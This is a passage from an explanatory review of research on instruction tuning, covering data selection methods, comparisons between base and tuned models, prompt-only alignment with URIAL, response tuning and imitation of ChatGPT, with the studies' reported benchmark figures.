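2. The researchers repeat the procedure with responses that ChatGPT has progressively improved, which gives them a model that predicts quality.
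3. They multiply each example's complexity score $c$ by its quality score $q$ and sort the whole pool by the product $s = c \cdot q$.
4. They work down the list and add an example only if it is sufficiently different from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. They measure the difference from LLaMA's internal representations of the two texts.

Liu and colleagues used DEITA to choose 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on them. The model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, against 5.84 for 6,000 random examples, 5.61 for 6,000 chosen by the AlpaGasus method and 4.29 for LIMA's thousand. To save money, they ran the AlpaGasus method on only 50,000 examples from the pool. LIMA's score suggests that a thousand examples are not enough for every purpose. But MT-Bench's questions are multi-turn, which puts LIMA at a disadvantage because its original thousand examples include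 no dialogues. DEITA may have an advantage on these questions, because it scores a conversation by adding up the scores for each turn, which should favour long conversations.

The researchers also tested the effect of quality alone, using both this pool and a weaker one made up of Alpaca, FLAN and two other collections. Choosing examples by predicted quality raised the score from 5.84 to 6.19 in the stronger pool and from 4.93 to 5.67 in the weaker one, so filtering helped more where there was more bad data to remove. Choosing the longest responses from the weaker pool gave 5.65, almost the same as using the trained quality model, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found with Alpaca.

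The diversity filter added about a third of a point in each pool. However, the random baseline for the weaker pool scored 4.93 in the quality experiment and 4.34 in the diversity experiment. Since two random baselines can differ by about 0.6 points, a gain of a third of a point from one comparison is not strong evidence that the filter helps.

### Random samples as the competition

A selection method is useful only if it beats picking examples at random, which costs nothing. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, put four methods to that test: AlpaGasus, DEITA, the longest responses, and a method called Cherry. Cherry ranks examples by the ratio

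$$\frac{\text{loss on the response, given the instruction}}{\text{loss on the response alone}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that seeing the instruction hardly helps the model predict the response, and Cherry ranks such examples as the most instructive. Diddee and Ippolito used the methods to select 1,000 to 10,000 examples at a time from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each selection.

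On AlpacaEval, with a correction for answer length, only DEITA consistently beat random samples, and its margin shrank by nearly 15% when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. Other rankings changed completely. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, Cherry was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who used the smaller trial to choose a method for the larger budget would have chosen badly.

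Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that none of the methods had chosen. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most of the tests. It seems that the methods do pick out better examples, but that an ordinary random sample includes enough of them to be hard to beat.

Selecting data can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that training on all of Alpaca cost about $16 in rented hardware. Choosing a subset cost about $13 with AlpaGasus, $34 with DEITA and $111 with Cherry, not including the cost of training.

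These pools are small compared with the hundreds of thousands or millions of examples that developers often use to fine-tune recent assistants. For *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 5.8 million examples from the sources behind TÜLU 2, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on various selections. The table gives average scores over seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading, coding and chat. In the two columns for 10,000 examples, the methods that target a particular test selected a separate training set for each test. In the last column, each score comes from a single model that took all seven tests.

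| How the examples were chosen | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Similarity under an embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| Cherry's ratio | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
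| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

Cherry's ratio and both perplexity rules did worse when selecting from 5.8 million examples than from 200,000, and at every pool size they did worse than balanced random sampling. A larger pool contains more good examples, but it also contains more strange ones, and a rule that favors extreme values will select them.

RDS+ was the clear exception. It starts from tens or hundreds of query examples that resemble what the finished model should do. It runs each query and each candidate through the base model and averages the model's internal activations into one list of numbers per text. It then goes through the queries in turn, adding the most similar remaining candidate for each, until the set is full. Ivison and colleagues also used RDS+ to choose 939,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B from the data considered for TÜLU 3. The resulting model averaged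 76.1, against 74.7 for balanced random sampling and 73.3 for the official TÜLU 3 model at the same stage of training.

The query examples for RDS+ usually came from the same distributions as the tests, an advantage the LIMA team did not have. When Ivison and colleagues instead took the queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, the average hardly changed with the TÜLU 2 pool (50.4), but with the TÜLU 3 pool it fell to 67.3, well below random selection. The model trained on the TÜLU 3 selection had the best chat score of all but did badly at reading comprehension. The experiment did not include AlpaGasus, DEITA or the longest-response rule, so we don't know whether DEITA's lead over random selection would hold in a pool of millions.

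Results from 2026 haven't settled the matter. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested methods of selecting examples for a particular task, mostly with Llama 2 7B and between 500 and 10,000 examples. Selection helped most when the budget was small, and random samples often matched or beat popular methods, especially at larger budgets. The best method on three of the five tasks compared examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would push the model's parameters, but RDS+ did better on school mathematics. The gradient method lost its advantage when the examples came from a different pool.

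### Where less data is enough

For chat quality as judged by people or other models, a few thousand examples can do as well as a much larger set that contains a lot of bad data. Chen and colleagues needed about 6,000 filtered examples to match all 52,000 in Alpaca. Liu and colleagues matched their full pool of 300,000 with 3,000. When they selected more, performance rose at first and then fell. Their selection method, DEITA, picks the highest-scoring examples first, so each later one is likely to be worse, and the decline doesn't mean that additional good data is harmful.

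Chen and colleagues tested the effect of quantity more cleanly. They drew random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 from their 9,000 filtered Alpaca examples, which kept average quality the same. The full 9,000 gave the best model on all four test collections, whereas LIMA's results plateaued as data was added. The difference may be due to variety, since Alpaca's instructions cover many kinds of task and Stack Exchange offers mainly questions and answers. If so, it supports the LIMA team's conjecture that more data helps when it adds variety.

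The random samples in Ivison and colleagues' study extend the comparison to much larger sets. Going from 10,000 to 326,000 unbalanced random examples, with roughly the same mixture of sources, raised the AlpacaEval score from 15.1 to 33.9 and the MMLU score from 46.9 to 52.2. School mathematics hardly changed, and coding fell slightly. Chat quality, which LIMA was supposed to get from a thousand examples, thus gained the most from extra data. However, some of the improvement may come from longer training, and more passes through the small set might have achieved that gain too. Every model made two passes through its data, which took about 160 parameter updates for the small set and 5,100 for the large one. LIMA's training took about 470 updates on a thousand examples.

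Small sets have done worse on some other measures, even when they did better on chat. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8 on MMLU when trained on filtered data and 40.9 when trained on all of Alpaca, and the 13-billion-parameter model showed a similar gap. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which of two responses follows an instruction, Diddee and Ippolito found that models trained on the full datasets consistently beat those trained on selected or random subsets. They also found that chat scores barely correlated with scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same training set depending on the benchmark.

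These losses don't always occur. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model did better in chat comparisons and on nearly every benchmark when fine-tuned on a selected tenth of Alpaca-GPT4, a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, than on the whole set.

Ivison and colleagues used RDS+ to choose 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, and training on them came within a tenth of a point of training on the full pool. Training on a selection of more than a million did better than the full pool. These results support discarding most of the data, but they don't support keeping only a thousand examples. The number needed also depends on how much the model has to do. Models trained on 10,000 examples chosen separately for each test averaged 50.5, while a single model for all seven tests needed 326,000 to do about as well.

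The base models in these experiments are old. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) still tested its new method on Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 2. Newer base models may need fewer examples, or the question may become whether fine-tuning helps at all. Nayak and colleagues found cases in which fine-tuning on even the best-chosen examples did not improve the model. That could happen if instruction data in the pretraining corpus had already taught the model the task.

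## How tuned models differ from base models, and how little reproduces the difference

To see what tuning changed, researchers have to compare a tuned model with its own base model, whereas experiments on training data compare tuned models with each other. Some researchers have checked, token by token, where the tuned and base models disagree. Others have tried to get assistant behaviour out of a base model with as little intervention as possible. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the disagreements should mostly concern wording, and a small intervention should remove most of them.

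### Where the two models disagree

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compares Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-Chat, the assistant Meta made from it with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The method has four steps.

1. Give the tuned model a question and let it write a whole answer, taking its most probable token every time.
2. For each position $t$ in that answer, give the base model the question and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer.
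3. Rank every token in the vocabulary by the probability that the base model assigns to it as the next token.
4. Look up the rank $\eta_t$ of the token that the tuned model wrote at that position.

A position counts as unshifted if $\eta_t = 1$, marginal if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is larger. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The researchers also tried Vicuna, a supervised fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, and the supervised Mistral-7B-Instruct. They put the share of shifted tokens at 5% to 7% in all three pairs. (The 92.2% figure implies nearly 8% for the first pair, and their conclusion gives the range as 5% to 8%.)

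The shifted tokens were often words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer or organise it. Facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. In one answer about the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and the tokens giving its weight and length.

The models disagreed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice had an average rank below five in the base model's ranking, and by the end the base model gave those choices probabilities close to 1. Lin and colleagues take this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

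### What the borrowed prefix hides

At every position, the method gives the base model everything the tuned model has written so far, which helps it a lot. The 77.7% therefore measures how often the two models would choose the same next token after the same text, not how similar their answers would be if each wrote alone. If the models agreed 77.7% of the time independently at each position, their first disagreement would come, on average, at the fourth or fifth token. From there, the base model might go on to write a second question.

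The prefix probably also explains some of the decline in the difference between the base and tuned models over the course of an answer. By the hundredth token, the base model is continuing an answer that is already polite and well organised.

Counting all tokens equally also inflates the agreement about facts. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an answer about who created Superman, the tokeniser splits the name Siegel in two. Once the text reads "Jerry Sie", a model can add "gel" with little knowledge of comics, so the surname's first token tests that knowledge much better than its last.

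Ranks can also exaggerate a difference. Later in the same answer, the tuned model called Superman's creators "comic book artists and writers". The base model ranked "artists" third and "writers" first, so this position counts as marginal. But the tuned model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%, and the phrase means the same in either order. The models' prompts also differed. The chat model got its official system prompt, with a long instruction to be respectful, honest and safe, while the base model got a bare template. Some of the measured shift may come from the system prompt rather than the training.

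These problems make the exact percentages hard to interpret, but more importantly, a small share of changed tokens may not mean a small change. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them could be "cannot", which Lin and colleagues count as stylistic even though it can turn an answer into a refusal. (A refusal that depends on its first few words may also be easy to get around.) Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the general point with chess engines. A weak engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

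In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) measured the effect of inserting a few tokens from a small tuned model into a base model's answer. The base model, Llama-2-70B, wrote until the probability of its most likely next token fell below 0.4. The much smaller Llama-2-7B-Chat then supplied one word, and the base model continued. The small model typically contributed around 10% of the tokens.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model alone answered 10.0% correctly and the small chat model alone 25.5%. Together they answered 46.2% correctly, close to the 48.5% of Llama-2-70B-Chat. In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the task is to find how many didn't make it. The base model immediately answered 21. When a small chat model supplied phrases such as "So, let's", the base model worked through the problem and reached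 the right answer, 17.

This is good evidence for elicitation. The small model was worse at mathematics than the pair, so much of the ability must have come from the large base model. It is also evidence that the changed tokens affect more than style, since they raised the score from 10% to 46%. But the method didn't always match the results of full tuning. With Google's Gemma 2 models, the 27-billion-parameter base model with a small helper scored 74.6% on the same problems, while the official tuned version of that size scored 85.4%.

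Fei and colleagues also found that the base model's predictions are usually uncertain where the tuned model differs from it. On GSM8K, when Llama-2-70B's most likely token had a probability below 0.1, its chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. This is consistent with tuning mainly selecting among several plausible continuations.

A similar pattern appears after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained this way, using answers to competition mathematics problems. The base and trained models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of token positions after one training recipe and more than 98% after another. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices while the base model was writing recovered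 the gains in accuracy, and the reverse swap erased them.

Training can therefore change few tokens and still greatly change what the model gets right. The team found that the training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model, which again suggests elicitation. They also found that supervised fine-tuning, the method LIMA used, changed the same base model's predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

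### Models that keep saying "wait"

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, show a different pattern. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the token comparison to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It measured how often smaller Qwen models' top choice of token differed from the one the reasoning model wrote as it solved problems. When the smaller model was an ordinary base or instruction-tuned model, the mismatch fell to about 20% early in the response, as it does for ordinary assistants, but then rose again and stayed at around 30%.

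The models disagreed mostly at the start of sentences, and the mismatch fell from about 40% to 15% over a sentence's first few tokens. They often disagreed on "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the researchers call thinking cues. The researchers conclude that reasoning ability is "not as superficial as instruction-following", because the models don't agree more as the prefix gets longer.

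The comparison has a weakness, since the reasoning model has 32 billion parameters and the others have 1.5 billion. The study also included a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on similar data, and its mismatch with the large one was low throughout, so size alone can't explain the rebound. But the small model might have learned the large one's phrasing without its ability, and the study did not include the 32-billion-parameter base model, which would have been the natural comparison.

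The word "wait" blurs the distinction between style and content. By Lin and colleagues' standard it is a discourse marker, as stylistic as "However", but in a chain of thought it can start a check that turns a wrong answer into a right one. Li and colleagues used this by having a large model write the opening tokens of sentences and a weaker model finish them. The pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult problems. If style tokens can have this effect, tuning may affect ability even when it mostly changes style tokens.

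### Retraining only the output layer

Another way to separate shallow changes from deep ones is by where in the network they occur. A transformer's layers combine information from all the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h_t$. The output layer then multiplies $h_t$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (a different group from the one behind AlpaGasus), left all the other layers of the base model as they were and learned only a correction to the output layer:

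$$\text{scores}_t = (W + \Delta W)\,h_t$$

They chose the output-layer correction $\Delta W$ to bring the base model's probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's on the same text. The output layer receives only the final hidden state and cannot combine earlier tokens in new ways. Anything the correction recovers must therefore already be in the base model's hidden states, in a form that a single matrix can read out. The researchers call this superficial knowledge.

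For Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, the correction recovered all of the chat models' improvement on tests of toxic and harmful output. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave the most harmful kind of response to 66% of harmful requests, while the corrected model and the chat model gave none. Averaged over the two sizes, the correction recovered 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful and informative, and 58% of the gain on school mathematics. At 7 billion parameters, the base model scored 3.7% in mathematics, the corrected model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%. The correction recovered less of the mathematics gain in other model families, about 25% for Mistral-7B and 38% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

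One example shows where the correction falls short. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 a dozen and 6 dozen small cheesecakes at \$55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered \$203. With the correction, it stated what it would calculate and correctly worked out \$204, \$160 and \$330, but then added them up to \$894. The chat model gave the correct total, \$694. Even when given the chat model's working, the base model's first choice for the leading digit was 8. The correction mostly changed tokens like "To" and "Therefore", whereas getting this digit right requires arithmetic.

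The correction also removed nearly all of the difference between the two models over the first ten tokens or so, but much less of it later. That fits the idea that an answer's opening is mostly a choice of format. Some of the differences that are hardest to remove therefore come late in an answer, where Lin and colleagues' averages look reassuringly small.

These percentages probably overstate how much the correction recovers, because Chen and colleagues trained and tested it on the same four datasets, though with different questions. The unrecovered part shows that tuning changed something in the deeper layers, but that change could still be elicitation if it makes the model use arithmetic it had already learned. For these models, the study does rule out the strongest reading of the style claim, that tuning only affects how the model words an answer it has already worked out.

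### A prompt in place of training

If the right opening makes a base model respond like an assistant, one fixed text might work for every question. Lin and colleagues wrote such a text, called URIAL, which contains a system prompt adapted from Llama-2-Chat's and three sample questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in total. The questions are about types of renewable energy, lawful ways to get a suspect to confess, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list and end with an offer of more help. The third is a refusal with a suggestion to talk to someone. The text goes before the user's question in the base model's input, and the model's weights stay unchanged.

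The test of URIAL used 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 malicious prompts for safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, compared with 4.46 for Vicuna and 4.47 for Llama-2-7B's chat version. With URIAL, stronger base models scored higher than their official assistants. Mistral-7B scored 4.63, compared with 4.44 after supervised fine-tuning, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.74, compared with 4.67 after RLHF. GPT-4's own answers scored about 4.8.

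The style of the examples seems to have mattered more than their subject. Llama-2-7B averaged only 3.18 with examples in a plain, short style. It reached 3.72 with examples that resembled each question, retrieved from a collection of 800,000, but this was still well below its score with the three fixed examples.

Tuning also appeared to damage the base model's knowledge in some cases. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the base Mistral-7B, prompted with URIAL, named Meta Platforms, but the tuned Mistral answered that the name was still Facebook, Inc.

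The scores are somewhat biased towards URIAL because answers earn higher marks for engagement and depth, which its examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues had people compare answers to 100 of the prompts. People preferred URIAL to the tuned Mistral 20.0% of the time, preferred the tuned model 8.9% of the time, and called 71.1% of pairs ties. For Llama-2-70B the figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. If each prompt counts as one vote, gaps this wide would occur by chance roughly 6% and 11% of the time. This is decent evidence that URIAL isn't much worse than tuning, but weak evidence that it is better. The researchers say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

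Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose group had trained models on Alpaca's thousand longest responses, replied in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They tested URIAL with nine base models on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. The table shows results for seven of these models. "Tuned" means the developer's own assistant, usually trained with both supervised and preference tuning.

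| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

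URIAL beat the tuned model on first turns with only two base models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two on which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. All nine tuned models had the higher average over both turns. URIAL did especially poorly on second turns, probably because its examples are single exchanges. Adding dialogues helped, as it had with LIMA. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's examples, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still more than a point below the tuned model.

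Lin and colleagues also found that the settings for generating text accounted for much of URIAL's apparent effect. When the models always took the most probable token, with a penalty for repeating tokens, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, while the tuned version did about equally well under every setting.

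This weakens the case for URIAL as a method but arguably strengthens the case for elicitation. If a base model answers questions reasonably well when it always outputs the most likely next token, it didn't need examples to learn how. Tuning seems to move so much probability onto good answers that even random sampling produces them, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues meant by selecting a subdistribution. The result may not hold for every base model, though. Llama-2-7B did badly in Lin and colleagues' bare-template tests, which used similar settings.

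To compare prompting with fine-tuning more directly, Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for both. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly equal first-turn scores up to about 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better for 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score. But prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, while fine-tuning kept improving up to 4,000, the largest number they tried. Fine-tuning also gave better second-turn responses, although all its examples were single-turn.

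A few examples in the prompt can achieve a surprising amount, and many more examples still help if the model is fine-tuned on them. This counts against taking URIAL as evidence that tuning is unnecessary. The extra benefit doesn't depend on preference data, because the comparison is with small-scale supervised fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues also tried altering URIAL's three examples. With only the answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94, almost as high as the 6.99 it scored with the complete examples. With only the questions, it scored lower than with no examples, and matching each question with another question's answer lowered the score to 5.04. The model apparently needed to see what an answer looks like, but not how answers relate to questions.

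### Answers without questions, poems and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues found the same thing in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on only the responses in the LIMA set, which they call response tuning, and compared it with a Llama-2-7B trained on the full instruction-response pairs. They used AlpacaEval's model judge with a correction for answer length. A model as good as the instruction-tuned one would win 50% of the time. The response-tuned model won 43.3%, and the untouched base model won 2.4%.

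This needs an explanation, because nothing in the training indicated which response belongs to which request. Hewitt and colleagues proposed that the base model already knows, and devised a test. Take two random pairs from the Alpaca data, $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$, and check whether

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

that is, whether the model gives an instruction's own response a higher probability than some other instruction's response. The base model passed 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 77.4%. Guessing would give 50%. (Neither figure could easily approach 100%, since short responses tend to get higher probabilities, relevant or not.) Instruction tuning thus did nothing to improve this ability.

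A model can pass this test and still fail to answer. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives probability 0.90 to another request, 0.08 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.02 to a cover letter. It ranks the recipe above the cover letter, but it will usually write another request. Now suppose that training on responses alone makes anything that looks like a response 50 times as likely relative to everything else. The weights become 0.90, 4 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives the recipe a probability of about 68%. The training raised both responses by the same factor, so the recipe is more likely than the cover letter only because the base model already ranked it higher.

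The researchers tested two less interesting explanations. In case the model relied on the words "user" and "assistant" in the template, they replaced them with meaningless tags, and response tuning still won 41.8% of the time. They also rewrote the 99 responses, out of 1,030, that began by restating the question, in case the model was learning from those. The win rate, this time with OLMo-7B, hardly changed.

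They then trained models on datasets that each covered a single task, such as writing a poem from its title, so the responses would be wrong for nearly any other request. The table gives the win rates of the resulting Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B models against models trained on the full LIMA set. OLMo-7B's developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pretraining.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
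|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on poems explained it in prose. The model trained on recipes began with a hyphen, as all its training recipes did, and then listed states with the origins of their names. The model trained on mathematics gave sensible answers to most requests but often finished with four hash marks and a number, the way its training solutions end. The model trained on chess was the exception and answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly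 because games start with one of very few moves, so the model learned to write an opening move whatever the request. A surprising variety of fine-tuning data can therefore produce an assistant, although not all data does.

The three rules use no training data. At each step, the researchers multiplied the base model's probability for each token by $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score the rules give that token, and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

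- The score for ending the answer rises steadily with length. After 50 tokens it is 3, which makes stopping about 20 times as likely relative to other tokens.
- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score. The word "I" gets −5, which makes it about 150 times less likely, because the base model tended to use it to begin needless refusals. Line breaks, list markers and exclamation marks get +1.
- Any token already in the answer gets −1.5.

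With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons, about the same as after training on poems or mathematics. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10% and 17%.

None of the rules refers to the request, so they can't supply a fact about Broadway actors or a reason to mention one. Anything relevant in the answers must come from the base model, which makes this unusually clear evidence for elicitation. Hewitt and colleagues did adjust the rules by hand until they worked on a set of trial prompts, which added some human judgement but no subject knowledge. The researchers printed three answers without selecting the best. All three were coherent, but by the researchers' own account only one, an explanation of kickball, really answered the question.

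The OLMo results make it less likely that instruction data hidden in pretraining explains the whole effect. Nobody can rule out some accidental exposure, though, because the web contains many questions with answers.

All these win rates are below 50%. The response-tuned Llama won 43.3% of its comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five training runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the 6.7-point shortfall. The instruction-tuned model evidently learned something from seeing the instructions. The models trained on poems or mathematics lost more than three-quarters of their comparisons, so broad instruction data adds a good deal beyond what they learned.

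The comparison model also set a low standard. It was a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on LIMA's thousand or so examples, and in Chen and colleagues' tests a model of that description solved 5.8% of school mathematics problems, against 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Coming close to such a model shows that the ability to answer requests was already in the base model, but it shows little about what more tuning can add.

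## Tests of knowledge and skill on objective benchmarks

Benchmarks with checkable answers can show whether fine-tuning has made a model more knowledgeable or better at solving problems, which a judge's preference can't. Several groups have used such benchmarks to test models before and after fine-tuning. Their results mostly support the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining, but are harder to reconcile with the claim that about a thousand examples are enough.

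### Learning ChatGPT's manner

In the month LIMA appeared, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, they collected about 50,000 dialogues that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this data. Crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

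Training on the broad collection, however, did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval or Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Adding more of the same data didn't help either. The researchers also trained models on 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

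| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same question again, it gave a list 83% of the time. The researchers also asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning method. The imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong. For instance, it wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but REINFORCE has no critic.

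The fall from 17 to 10 may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The researchers scored Natural Questions by exact match, so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences can lose points for correct answers. Training on the 6,000 short questions teaches the model the format that scores well. But long answers are less of a problem on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and broad imitation didn't raise that score either.

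Larger base models did score higher on the benchmarks. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains it to extract what it already knows. This supports the LIMA team's claim about knowledge, but the same study weakens the human votes they offered as evidence. Crowd workers rated one model equal to or better than ChatGPT most of the time, although it scored roughly half as high on factual questions. LIMA was rated equal to or better than Bard 58% of the time, and it could also trail Bard on factual questions by a similar margin. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so they may have the same bias towards confident prose.

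### How scores grow with data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how much more fine-tuning data improves particular skills. They started from base models in the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families and trained them on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed. They chose four kinds of task:

- School mathematics, with training and test problems from GSM8K.
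- Questions that need two facts in sequence, from a dataset called SubQA. One asks what government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, so the model has to recall Shirley Temple before it can name her post.
- Python programming, tested on HumanEval+.
- Following precise instructions, tested on IFEval after training on either Conifer, a dataset of requests with many constraints, or the simpler Dolly.

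They found that scores rose roughly as a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the score in percent, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. Doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/b}$. If $b = 5$, that factor is about 1.15, so a model that scores 40% would reach 46% with twice the data and 53% with four times as much. After seven doublings the formula gives 106%, which is impossible. The curve must flatten at some point, and it describes only the range that the researchers tested.

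The table shows how much each doubling raises the score, calculated from the fitted values of $b$. These are proportional increases, not percentage points.

| Task | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 13.5% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| Two-step questions | 7.7% | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Programming | 10.2% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Instructions, trained on Conifer | 7.2% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
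| Instructions, trained on Dolly | 4.9% | 4.7% | 3.3% |

On the fitted curves, Mistral-7B's mathematics score rises from about 21% after 100 examples to 49% after 7,500, so stopping at 100 would lose about 28 points. Llama-3-8B's programming score rises only from about 33% after 100 examples to 40% after 10,000, which is close to what a supporter of LIMA might expect. Each doubling of the data also improved all three models more with Conifer than with Dolly, which fits the claim that better examples are worth more.

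The choice of base model mattered even more. After 1,000 mathematics examples, Llama-2-7B scored about 15% and Llama-2-70B about 61% on the fitted curves. A model that was better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better afterwards, regardless of the amount of data.

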